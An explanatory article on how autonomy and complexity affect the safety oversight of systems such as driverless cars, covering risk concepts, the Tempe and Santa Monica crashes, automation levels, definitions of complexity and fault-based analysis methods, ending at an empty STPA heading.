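# How autonomy changes the oversight of complex safety-critical systems

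## What does oversight of a safety-critical system consist of?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misbehaviour can injure or kill people. Examples include aircraft, railway signals, infusion pumps and cars. Oversight is how people outside the moment-to-moment running of such a system check, limit and correct it. For example, a supervisor watches a screen, a company manager grounds a fleet, or a government inspector refuses a permit. Most of these arrangements developed around machines with a person at the controls. Autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control, remove that person. Cars illustrate the change well because almost everyone knows what a driver does.

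### Harm, hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in narrow senses. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Royal Academy of Engineering, uses "harm" to mean physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. A van at the kerb that hides the pavement from approaching traffic is a hazard even if nobody steps out from behind it. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

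Severity needs separate attention. A driver who slows down beside the van has no influence over whether a child runs out, but makes a collision much less likely to be fatal. According to *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, a chapter of Britain's Highway Code, a car that hits a pedestrian at 40 mph will probably kill, while at 20 mph the chance of death is 1 in 20. Engineers often grade severity in words because numbers are hard to get. On an example scale from McDermid and colleagues, a single minor injury is "minor", one death is "critical" and several deaths are "catastrophic".

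Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. It never reaches zero, and doing nothing can carry risks of its own, as when a hospital withholds a treatment. Engineers therefore define safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, and somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Civil aviation sets a numerical limit of at most one catastrophic event per billion flying hours. Other industries use a grid of likelihood against severity, or a legal principle.

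### Governance, management, and the task itself

McDermid and colleagues divide the work of keeping residual risk acceptable into three layers. Governance consists of the laws, regulations and standards through which public authorities express how much risk society will accept. In the management layer, organisations coordinate the design, operation and maintenance of a system. The task and technical layer covers the machine, its safety analysis, and the work of the people who use it. It also includes people who never agreed to be involved, such as pedestrians.

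One crash provides a driving example for every layer. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) takes the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, and sorts them by layer.

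At the task and technical layer, the software classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the label changed. It calculated that a collision was unavoidable 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking, because its designers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms and had assumed that an attentive operator would take over, but the operator was watching her phone. At the management layer, Uber's risk assessment procedures were inadequate, and the company had no way to deal with operators who grew complacent. At the governance layer, Arizona's transport department oversaw the testing ineffectively.

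The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the most probable cause. Burton and colleagues put more weight on the upper layers, where they think the technical shortcomings and the operator's behaviour partly originated. These explanations are compatible, because the operator looked away and the company had relied on her attention as its last line of defence.

### What conventional oversight relies on

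Conventional oversight begins with a fixed, written specification of what the system must do and the limits within which it must operate. Engineers then ask how each part could fail to meet it. For a car's brakes, they ask what would happen if the driver pressed the pedal and got no response, if the car braked without being told to, or if it braked with the wrong force. Where a failure could hurt someone, they strengthen the part, duplicate it or add a warning. Most of this work happens during design. An authority then approves the product before anyone may use it, on the understanding that the product sold will match the one it approved.

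The last support is a trained operator, who handles whatever the designers did not foresee. McDermid and colleagues distinguish robustness, a system's ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, its ability to absorb unforeseeable ones. In an ordinary car, the engineers provide much of the robustness and the driver provides most of the resilience. For example, the specification for a braking system does not have to mention ice cream vans, because the driver knows that children may run into the road near one.

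The other parts of oversight depend on the human operator. The specification can be short, the list of failures finite and the approval a single event because a person will deal with whatever they leave out. Burton and colleagues cite human error as by far the greatest contributing factor in fatal accidents on UK roads, with vehicle defects contributing in only 2 per cent. These figures cover only fatal accidents, so they omit every occasion when a driver saw trouble coming and slowed down. They can be read as evidence that vehicle parts are well engineered and as a case for replacing drivers, but a replacement has to do this preventive work as well.

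### Driving automation levels and the operational design domain

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels describe how much of the driving the car has taken over.

| Level | Name | Who drives | Who steps in when the system reaches its limits |
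|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human | The human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, with sustained help in steering or in speed control | The human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed while the human watches the road | The human, with or without warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, in limited conditions | The human, when the system asks |
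| 4 | High driving automation | The system, in limited conditions | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

At levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software together form an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while engaged. The levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles, so the same car may operate at level 2 in a motorway traffic jam and at level 0 on a side street.

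The levels also describe what the design expects of each party, regardless of what that party does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. A level therefore specifies who should be watching, but not whether anyone is or how well the system drives.

The "limited conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the developer designed the feature. One level 4 taxi might have an ODD of dry city streets below 45 mph, and another might be limited to a single airport loop. Human drivers have no close equivalent, because a driving licence covers fog, gravel and unfamiliar roads, and the driver decides when the fog is too thick to drive.

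### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

From some way off, an attentive driver sees a van parked near a school at half past eight in the morning. The driver also notices the time, the school sign and a car door opening, judges that a child may appear, and slows down. *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, in the Highway Code, instructs drivers to go carefully and slowly past parked vehicles, to be particularly aware of young pedestrians near schools, and to choose "a speed suitable for the conditions". It gives no figure for that speed. The state leaves each driver to decide how many miles per hour is suitable, and licenses people who have shown an examiner that they can.

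Suppose a pedestrian steps out anyway, and the driver brakes too late. The driver stops, calls for help and then answers for the outcome to a police officer, an insurer and perhaps a court. McDermid and colleagues set two conditions for moral responsibility: control over the action and knowledge of its likely consequences. Blame is easy to assign here because a driver who is at the wheel and looking at the van ordinarily meets both.

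A very similar collision on 23 January 2026 involved a car with nobody in it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account that relies on video from the car and a school camera and gives no probable cause. A Waymo level 4 taxi had just let a passenger out in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It turned a corner and passed a queue of stopped cars at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran into the road between that car and a large SUV ahead of it. The taxi braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

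Noticing had moved to the sensors and software, and so to the people who designed and tested them. Waymo's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), reports that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the system did this part of the job much better than a person would have.

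The comparison starts, however, when the girl came into view, with the car already doing 17 mph. A careful driver begins reducing the risk earlier, when choosing a speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened its investigation on that point. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and how the system is meant to behave around schools.

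By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at 15 mph instead of 17 mph, equally hard and on the same stretch of road, would have stopped short of the girl. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 289 − 36 = 253 for slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph, but only 225 for stopping from 15 mph. The calculation is rough because a slower car would also have met her at a different point in her run, and it does not prove that 17 mph was too fast. The limit at the spot was 25 mph, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

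Waymo's engineers had decided months or years earlier how the system would pick its speed near a school, whether by writing a rule or by training it on examples, so no individual chose 17 mph that morning. The fleet's operator decides which streets the cars serve and when. The regulator can narrow these choices. Under rules announced in April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department may restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. Several organisations therefore now make in advance the judgements that one driver used to make on the spot. NHTSA estimated that 3,067 vehicles were running the same generation of Waymo's system, so a poor choice of speed near schools would affect all of them, as would its correction.

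After the crash, a Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, did some of the work a driver would have done, calling the emergency services and later sending the car directions for moving to the kerb. The NTSB classes this as remote assistance, which means that a human elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice.

California needed a new law to make someone answerable for how a driverless car drives. Previously, a police officer who saw one run a red light had nobody to cite. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an article for a police readership, describes this gap as long-standing. Since 1 July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) directs the officer to leave the notice with the car's registration papers or hand it to a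 company representative at the scene. The company must send it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous. The department then investigates. It may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explicitly divides the driver's legal duties. It creates a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not liable for how the car drives while the system is driving. That person keeps a driver's other obligations. In proposals that preceded the Act, the Scottish Law Commission listed insurance, loads and children's seat belts among these. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the developer, is responsible for how the car drives. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

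*Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), part of the official notes, explains that the entity faces civil sanctions if the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver. Human driving is also still the standard for safety. *Explanatory Notes* (2024) gives the aim as a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

The law can hold a company responsible for a crash, but no one person now has both control of the car and knowledge of its surroundings. The engineers who determined how the taxi would behave near schools controlled its speed but didn't know about that queue of cars. The employee in Michigan learned of the girl after the car had hit her. People still do the driver's work, but they do much of it in advance, remotely and for thousands of cars at a time. Can they do it well enough to keep the residual risk acceptable, and how could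 anyone outside the company tell?

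## When is a system complex, and when is it autonomous?

Complexity and autonomy weaken oversight in different ways. Nobody can predict everything a complex system will do, while an autonomous system may have nobody at the controls to deal with what its designers missed. A system can have one property without the other. A power grid is complex even though people run it from control rooms, and a robot can patrol an empty yard by itself without surprising its designers.

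### The marks of a complex system

The University of York study by McDermid and colleagues defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show behaviour the individual parts do not. The system is complex if some of that behaviour emerges from interactions between the parts and could not be predicted from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Emergence is also central to SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026), from a working group of Britain's Safety Critical Systems Club. The guidance defines it more loosely, as any behaviour that cannot be explained by examining the individual components.

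The looser wording covers a great deal. A car can carry a family and its luggage although no single spring or wheel can, and McDermid and colleagues give this load-carrying capability as an example of emergence. Yet an engineer who knows the parts and how they fit together can calculate the load, so under their own definition this capability should not count as emergent.

They also mention motorway "shockwaves", which are a much better example. On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and half a mile back the traffic stops, with no crash or roadworks ahead. An inspector who examined every car in the jam would find nothing wrong with any of them. The jam results from a tipping point, or mode transition, where the behaviour of the whole system changes radically without an obvious trigger.

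The same jam illustrates most of the other marks of complexity. Traffic is non-linear, so similar disturbances can have a proportionate effect, a huge one or none. For example, a tap on the brakes can stop a mile of cars at 5 p.m. but have no effect at 5 a.m. Traffic has coupled feedback, because each driver reacts to the cars ahead and thereby affects the drivers behind. It organises itself, since no central controller arranges the cars into a wave. The jam also has a permeable boundary, because it persists while cars join at the back and leave at the front.

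McDermid and colleagues also include inertia, a delay before a shock or an intervention has any visible effect. If a road authority lowers the speed limit and collisions fall a year later, it may not know whether the new limit was the reason. Some complex systems can also absorb shocks and the loss of parts. This can be useful, and engineers build feedback into machines to achieve this. For example, an aircraft engine's controls maintain the thrust the pilot demanded when the plane flies into a rainstorm.

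These properties make a complex system hard to steer. The same intervention may work once and fail the next time, so McDermid and colleagues favour what they call stewardship, in which people continually make modest changes and watch what happens. This approach is hard to reconcile with a single approval before use. Researchers have found early warning signs of tipping points in some systems, but predicting what happens after one is even harder.

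### Large systems, complicated systems and systems nobody designed

A system can have many parts without being complex. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) calls a system "complicated" if people can untangle the relationships between its elements and become sufficiently certain about cause and effect. *Managing Variations in Meaning* (Sutherland, Beale and colleagues, 2025) lists this definition alongside several rivals. A gearbox is complicated in INCOSE's sense because it has many parts, but its designers can trace how turning one shaft will turn another.

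The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, has very few parts but is complex. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every turn, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. It isn't apparent from these rules that one arrangement of five live cells will move diagonally across the grid forever, or that another will spread and keep changing for 1,103 turns before it settles.

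McDermid and colleagues use the game to show that complexity depends on the nature of the interactions rather than their number. They think small systems built with machine learning are also likely to be complex, especially if they keep learning in use.

The origin of a system matters too. *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems* (McDermid, Garnett and colleagues, 2021) separates engineered systems, which people designed at least partly on purpose, from ad hoc systems, which arise when independently conceived systems come to interact or depend on one another. According to the paper, the coronavirus pandemic provided many examples of ad hoc systems. The taxi, the traffic lights and the school's timetable also form one at half past eight in the morning, since nobody designed them to work as a single system. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safer Complex Systems Working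 Group (SCSWG)* page describes new complex systems that arise when people combine existing systems and services and then use them for safety purposes.

A designed system usually has an owner whom a regulator can question, while an ad hoc system may have hundreds of owners, each responsible for one piece. McDermid and colleagues cite the relief effort in Haiti, where thousands of organisations struggled to coordinate the work or even evaluate it afterwards. A robotaxi is a designed system that operates inside an ad hoc one, so its developer can test the car thoroughly but has no authority over the traffic.

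### Does complexity depend on who is looking?

Engineers disagree about what makes a system complex. Sutherland and colleagues broke eight published definitions into their elements and found that no two matched. A US Department of Defense research programme defined complex systems purely by their non-linear, emergent and adaptive behaviour. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included in its definition systems that are difficult to "describe, understand, predict, manage, design, or change". In a more recent INCOSE definition, a system is complex when people do not fully understand how its elements relate, and so cannot be certain enough about cause and effect.

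Under the INCOSE definition, complexity depends partly on the observer. The same braking software could be complicated to the team that wrote it and complex to an inspector new to it. It could also stop being complex once someone had studied it enough. The York definition depends on what nobody could predict, and so on the tools available for prediction, although it appears to describe the system itself.

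The Game of Life, the York team's own example, does not meet that definition if the definition is taken literally. A computer that has the rules and the starting pattern can produce every later state exactly, so knowledge of the parts and their interactions does predict the behaviour. The definition works better if "predict" means finding the answer without running the game step by step. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. This limit comes from the rules of the game, so a more skilled analyst would face it too.

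Road traffic is unpredictable partly because nobody knows all the rules that drivers and pedestrians follow. Researchers can build traffic models in which jams form without an obvious cause, and a road authority can use them to estimate how crowded a motorway must be before this starts to happen. Although the models can't identify the driver who will set off tomorrow's jam, they make jams foreseeable enough for the authority to take precautions, such as lowering speed limits at busy times.

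A system can therefore still be complex after one of its behaviours has been modelled. The York definition requires only that *some* behaviour be unpredictable, and other unpredictable behaviours may remain. McDermid and colleagues, who wrote the definition, also seem to accept that emergent behaviour can be simulated. They class the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as systemic failures, meaning failures of the whole system, pilots included, that arose from interactions. They add that a simulation with pilots responding to failures might have revealed the problem in advance.

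Both readings are useful for oversight. If the limit lies in the system, more analysis will not remove it, and somebody has to keep monitoring the system after approval. If it lies in the observer, what each party knows matters, because a developer with its own simulator and years of driving records may foresee behaviour that would surprise the regulator. The INCOSE wording describes that gap well, but its weakness is that engineers who wrongly believe they understand their system will call it complicated rather than complex.

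### What it means for a machine to be autonomous

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomous systems as those able "to take decisions free from direct human control". The word "direct" is important because people can still control an autonomous system indirectly. Waymo's engineers, for example, influence how its taxis drive by building and training the software, but nobody chooses each turn of the wheel.

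*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomy slightly differently, as a system's capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control. A system that makes thousands of small decisions but needs a person to step in every ten minutes counts as more autonomous under the SACE definition than under this one. Other schemes that Porter and colleagues reviewed measure how long a machine can run unaided, or whether it needs people only as a fallback.

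Emergency braking shows why a yes-or-no definition is not enough. The system decides to brake without input from the driver, which on a literal reading makes it autonomous. But it only brakes, for a second or two, in a car that a human is driving. INSYTE, short for "intelligent systems", handles such cases by scoring a system from 0 to 5 on eight separate scales. Two cover freedom from human operators, and the other six describe how its designers built it, what it does and where it works. The table includes Porter and colleagues' scores for three driving components from an imagined manufacturer.

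| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 | Emergency braking | Motorway overtaking | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Engineers wrote every rule | Engineers mostly set high-level objectives | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Adaptiveness | Works only where nothing is uncertain or changes | Copes with unforeseen change and learns from it | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Breadth of functionality | One type of task | Variants of many types of task | 1 | 3 | 5 |
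| Depth of functionality | One routine step | Many very complex steps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else is present | Unlimited kinds of object and interaction | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism | Almost no change | Change that is frequent, fast or large in at least two of these ways | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | Needs constant human intervention | Needs none | 3 | 2 | 1 |
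| Independence from oversight | Needs constant monitoring | Auditors look only after accidents and incidents | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The intersections component has the most sophisticated software but the least independence. It must handle roundabouts, unprotected turns and pedestrians who cross without warning, and a person must watch it continuously because it is still in early development or under close test control. The last two scores therefore partly reflect how much freedom people have decided to allow, while the other six give some idea of how hard it would be to justify allowing more.

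Underspecification also broadens the idea of autonomy. An engineer who writes an explicit rule for slowing near schools has decided what the car will do, while one who trains the car on examples has left part of that decision to the training process. Porter and colleagues describe this as independence from the engineer, which comes before independence from the operator. A car may gain much of this independence from the engineer while a human still sits behind the wheel.

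### One scale or eight

Most industries still rank autonomy on a single scale, as SAE does for cars. Porter and colleagues object that such scales combine different characteristics. A taxi that circles an airport and one that crosses a city centre can both be SAE level 4. They also find that the scales lack detail, and note that the car industry uses terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get round regulatory uncertainty about the definition of level 3. During debates on what became the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, a British minister told Parliament that the SAE levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards". The same level number can also mean different things in different industries. A level 3 car relies on a human as its fallback, but a level 3 ship in one maritime scheme does not.

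The criticism most relevant to safety is that people can mistake a low number for a low risk. The overtaking component in the table scores 4 for depth and for both environmental dimensions, yet a buyer might take it for a modest aid because it needs a supervising driver. Porter and colleagues argue that even expert users are unlikely to be able to check, in real time, a system with great functional depth. Marketing can also mislead by overstating what a system can do. They cite research in which the name "Autopilot", used for a level 2 system, gave people an unjustified sense of its safety.

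Some of these complaints are about misuse. SAE's levels describe who drives and who must step in, while the operational design domain covers roads and weather. A person in the driving seat needs to know who is driving and who must step in, and cannot work that out from an eight-pointed chart while the car is moving. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that single scales have helped people compare systems, plan development and discuss how to divide work between humans and machines. Some US states have used the SAE levels in legislation.

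INSYTE's eight scores allow 6⁸ combinations, or about 1.7 million, but finer distinctions help only if different people would assign the same scores. There is little evidence that they would. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the scheme on systems from their own fields, and 15 thought it potentially useful to their organisation, profession or projects, but this survey of opinion did not measure whether two teams would score the same machine alike. Some participants struggled to choose between neighbouring levels. In one published example, two versions of a robot receive different scores for underspecification, 2 and 3, with identically worded justifications.

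INSYTE recommends choosing the higher level in doubtful cases, so as not to underestimate risk. This is sensible for a safety review, but comparisons between manufacturers would be unreliable if only some followed the advice. The scheme is more convincing as a list of things to discuss before anyone relies on a single number.

### Four systems compared

The two properties give four combinations, although none of the real examples fits perfectly.

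| System | Is it complex? | Is it autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi in a city | Yes | Yes, within its operational design domain |
| Motorway driver-assistance system | Yes, if the driver and traffic count as part of it | No, a driver supervises it throughout |
| Power grid | Yes | No, although many of its controls act automatically |
| Rule-following robot on a closed site | Hardly | Yes |

A robotaxi drives on much the same streets as the intersections component, but without a person in the car to watch it. It combines the most demanding environment scores with high independence scores, which makes it the hardest of the four to oversee. The driver-assistance system still has a human driver, who becomes another interacting part. Drivers may pay less attention because the software performs well, and the combination can then behave in ways that neither a software test nor a driving test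 would reveal.

Power grids are one of the standard examples of complexity in Engineering X's *Concepts and definitions in Systems*. A grid has operators, so a regulator knows whom to train and question, but those operators may be unable to foresee how a disturbance will spread.

The robot is the hardest case to classify. Porter and colleagues describe four versions of a machine that inspects solar farms. The first follows an ordered list of points and avoids obstacles by fixed rules, while an operator monitors it remotely. Without the operator, it would be a simple autonomous machine, and its engineers could list most of what it might do. The third version runs without live monitoring, but it uses machine learning to help avoid collisions and can update its learned models after each mission. That brings it closer to the small learning systems that the York team expects to be complex. Even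 the first version scores 4 out of 5 for environmental dynamism, because wildlife moves around the site and the light changes. The later versions, which also encounter maintenance workers, score 5.

### Where does the system end?

Every entry in that table depends on where someone drew the system's boundary. One participant in the INSYTE trial could not tell whether the user of a medical decision-support tool was part of the system. Driver assistance poses the same problem. Engineers must assess whether the software steers and brakes correctly, and if they count the driver as part of the system, they must also assess how people behave after an hour with nothing to do. Uber's designers relied on the operator in Tempe to stay attentive, but the operator's attention lapsed.

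The Santa Monica collision looks different at each of three scales. If the system is one car, the visible hazards are that it detects a child too late, misjudges her path or brakes too weakly. The organisation to oversee is the developer, and the evidence comes from the car's sensors, software and brakes.

If the system is the fleet, an inspector can also see a misjudgement that every car shares, and hazards that testing a single car would not expose, such as a shortage of remote assistants when many cars need help at once. Oversight must then also cover the people who decide where to send the cars and how many assistants to employ.

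If the system is the traffic around the school, the hazards include the queue of parents' cars, the large vehicles that hide children from view and the 15 mph zone that ends a few yards before the crash site. The school, the city and the parents all influence these hazards, but a vehicle regulator has little power over any of them. Some harms appear only at this scale or a larger one. McDermid and colleagues point out that the damage from car pollution results from how whole populations of cars are used over time, so it can't be seen in one car at one moment.

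The boundary also changes how autonomous the system is. The taxi makes its own driving decisions, but the taxi service includes remote assistants, dispatchers and managers who can withdraw the cars. A company can therefore accurately say that its cars are autonomous and that humans supervise its service. Anyone comparing two companies' claims needs to check that both companies are describing the same system.

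Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to an individual autonomous system. They include its interactions with other vehicles and people, but leave out the additional problems of several autonomous systems working together. This keeps the analysis manageable, and a developer has most control over its own vehicle. However, a developer could follow the guidance faithfully without examining how its cars behave as a group. Burton and colleagues warn that a "vehicle-centric" approach may be inadequate for automated driving.

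A wider boundary is not always better, because each extension adds interactions that nobody can fully analyse and organisations that can blame one another. The Engineering Professors' Council's *Complex Systems Toolkit* suggests that engineers may benefit from acknowledging several boundaries for the same system. Doing so also helps oversight because, as McDermid and colleagues observe, the choice of boundary reflects the biases of whoever makes it, and a manufacturer has an obvious interest in a boundary that excludes awkward hazards. A regulator that receives a safety analysis of the car can ask the company for another covering the fleet, but it may find that no single organisation could produce one for the traffic outside the school.

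## Which accidents do traditional causal models miss, and do newer methods find them?

Regulators ask for a safety analysis to learn how a system could hurt people and what could cause each kind of harm. Where engineers look for those causes depends on how they think accidents happen. For most of the twentieth century, they thought of an accident as a chain of events that starts when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. This model works for a burst brake hose but less well for a modern car, which can hit somebody even when every part does what its designers specified.

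### Faults, errors and failures

*Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) traces the idea of an accident as a chain of events to H. W. Heinrich's "domino model" of 1931, in which a worker's injury is the last domino in a row and removing any earlier one prevents it. The psychologist James Reason later drew a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. His model also covers mistakes that managers made long before the accident, such as Uber's reliance on one operator's attention in Tempe.

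McDermid and colleagues describe the causal chain behind many of today's safety methods, in the form given by the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie. It begins with a fault in a component, such as a cracked solder joint in a wheel-speed sensor. The fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, such as a false speed in the braking computer's memory. If the computer then releases a wheel that was gripping the road, the car brakes less than the driver demanded, which is a failure. The failed braking unit is a fault in the car as a whole, so the chain starts again one level up.

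Engineers can intervene at each link in the causal chain. They can prevent faults with better solder, tolerate them with a spare sensor, remove them through testing, and forecast how many will remain.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long criticised this way of thinking. According to Monkhouse, she objects that an investigator can remove a symptom and leave the underlying cause in place. The investigator also has no obvious point at which to stop tracing events backwards. The joint cracked because a supplier changed its solder, the supplier did so because the carmaker wanted a lower price, and so on.

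### Working down from the accident and up from the parts

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). The engineer writes the accident at the top of a page and works out which combinations of events could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the event above them, and an OR gate joins events that could each cause it alone. The engineer then does the same for each of those events, until every branch ends in a basic event, such as a broken part.

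Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. The engineer lists every component, every way it can fail and what would follow. A camera's picture, for example, might freeze, go dark or arrive late. The engineer usually scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. The product can mislead because, on scales of 1 to 5, a rare but deadly fault that scores 5 × 1 × 4 ties with a frequent nuisance that scores 2 × 5 × 2. FMEA also considers only one cause at a time, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), so engineers often draw a fault tree as well.

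In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of five or six people takes each intended behaviour in the design and uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to ask how the real behaviour could deviate from it.

### Two sensors, and then fog

Suppose engineers want to know how often a driverless car will fail to brake for a pedestrian. The car fails to brake if its computer fails, its brakes fail, or its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) both fail. An OR gate joins these three causes, and an AND gate joins the two sensor failures. The numbers that follow are invented.

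If two sensors each fail on 1 journey in 10,000, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same journey is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, that cause alone disables both on 1 journey in 100,000. The chance that their other failures coincide is (0.9/10,000)², or about 1 in 123 million, which is too small to matter.

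| What goes wrong on a journey | If sensors fail independently | If a tenth of sensor failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The computer fails | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| The brakes fail | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Both sensors fail | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Any of these | About 1 in 4.8 million | About 1 in 98,000 |

The second sensor therefore makes total blindness ten times rarer, rather than the 10,000 times given by the simple calculation. A fault tree is very good at exposing this kind of mistake if the engineer asks what the two sensors have in common.

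In the same example, fog on 1 journey in 1,000 is thick enough to hide the pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar. The camera takes a sharp picture of grey fog, and the lidar correctly measures the distance to water droplets, so both would pass any diagnostic test. But fog blinds the car a hundred times more often than a failure of the shared power supply would.

Fog fits poorly in a standard fault tree, though a good engineer would probably include it. Engineers take a camera's failure rate from records of broken cameras, but how often a working camera encounters fog depends on where and when the company sends the car. The tree also treats each event as either happening or not, whereas fog reduces visibility by degrees, and how much visibility the car needs depends on its speed. Adding a third sensor of the same kind, the usual remedy, would not help because fog would impair it equally.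 The car needs a different type of sensor, a lower speed, or an operational design domain that excludes fog.

A fault tree that covers only broken parts is finite because the car has a finite number of parts, but the list of outside conditions that could contribute to an accident has no obvious end. An engineer who adds fog must also consider low sun, spray from lorries, snow on signs and a man carrying a mirror across the road.

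### Harm when nothing is broken

Engineers call the car's weakness in this example a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in what designers specified or in what the system can do that can cause harm without any fault. The fog is a triggering condition, a circumstance in the environment that exposes the insufficiency. Harm of this kind requires both, so the car's inability to see through fog is harmless in a clear desert, and fog is much less dangerous if the car slows to walking pace.

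McDermid and colleagues describe a case from 2017, when Volvo began testing an automated driving system in Australia. Its Swedish designers had trained the system to recognise deer and elk and predict their paths, but it could not handle the way kangaroos move. Kangaroos account for 90 per cent of the country's collisions between vehicles and animals. Nothing in the car had broken, and the same software might have worked well on a Swedish forest road.

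The Tempe crash is also partly an accident of this kind. The software was designed to restart its path prediction each time it relabelled the woman, so an engineer looking for a broken component would not have found one.

The car industry's main standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) argue in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* that following the standard does not by itself make a product safe, because a safe product must also avoid hazards when nothing malfunctions. For example, if a car has no driver to slow down in fog, its engineers must plan for fog in advance.

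### Other limits of the fault-based methods

McDermid and colleagues identify five limits of the established methods when applied to complex systems. One is that harm can occur without a fault, and another is that a system's boundary can be uncertain. For example, a fault tree for one taxi will leave out the queue of parents' cars outside a school.

A third limit is the semantic gap, the difference between a system's written specification and what designers and society intend it to do. A person can understand the instruction "stop somewhere safe", but to specify it for a vehicle, someone must decide whether a bus stop, a narrow verge or a driveway that an ambulance might need counts as safe. Goals can also conflict. McDermid and colleagues point out that a vehicle may have to break a traffic rule to reach the state of least risk, as human drivers do when they cross a solid line to get round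 an obstruction. Until somebody settles such questions, engineers cannot say which behaviour counts as a failure, so they cannot build a fault tree, which starts from a defined failure.

Engineers also need a model of how faults spread before they can trace them, and in a complex system some faults and some routes are unknown. This led the sociologist Charles Perrow to develop normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with little time or slack for anyone to intervene, as when cars follow one another closely at 70 mph.

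Inevitable accidents can still be rare. McDermid and colleagues describe aviation as highly complex, yet accidents on scheduled commercial flights killed only 50 people worldwide in 2017, the safest year on record. The figure rose to 514 in 2018, so one good year is weak evidence either way. If Perrow is right, a regulator may gain more by requiring bigger gaps and lower speeds than by requiring a longer list of hazards.

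Finally, systems change. An engineer draws a fault tree for one design in one setting, and the tree stays the same when the developer updates the software, the city adds a cycle lane or pedestrians learn that the taxis always yield to them. McDermid and colleagues want analysts to keep re-evaluating the risk and to look for measurements that give early warning of a change.

### STPA, worked through for a car that may need to pull over

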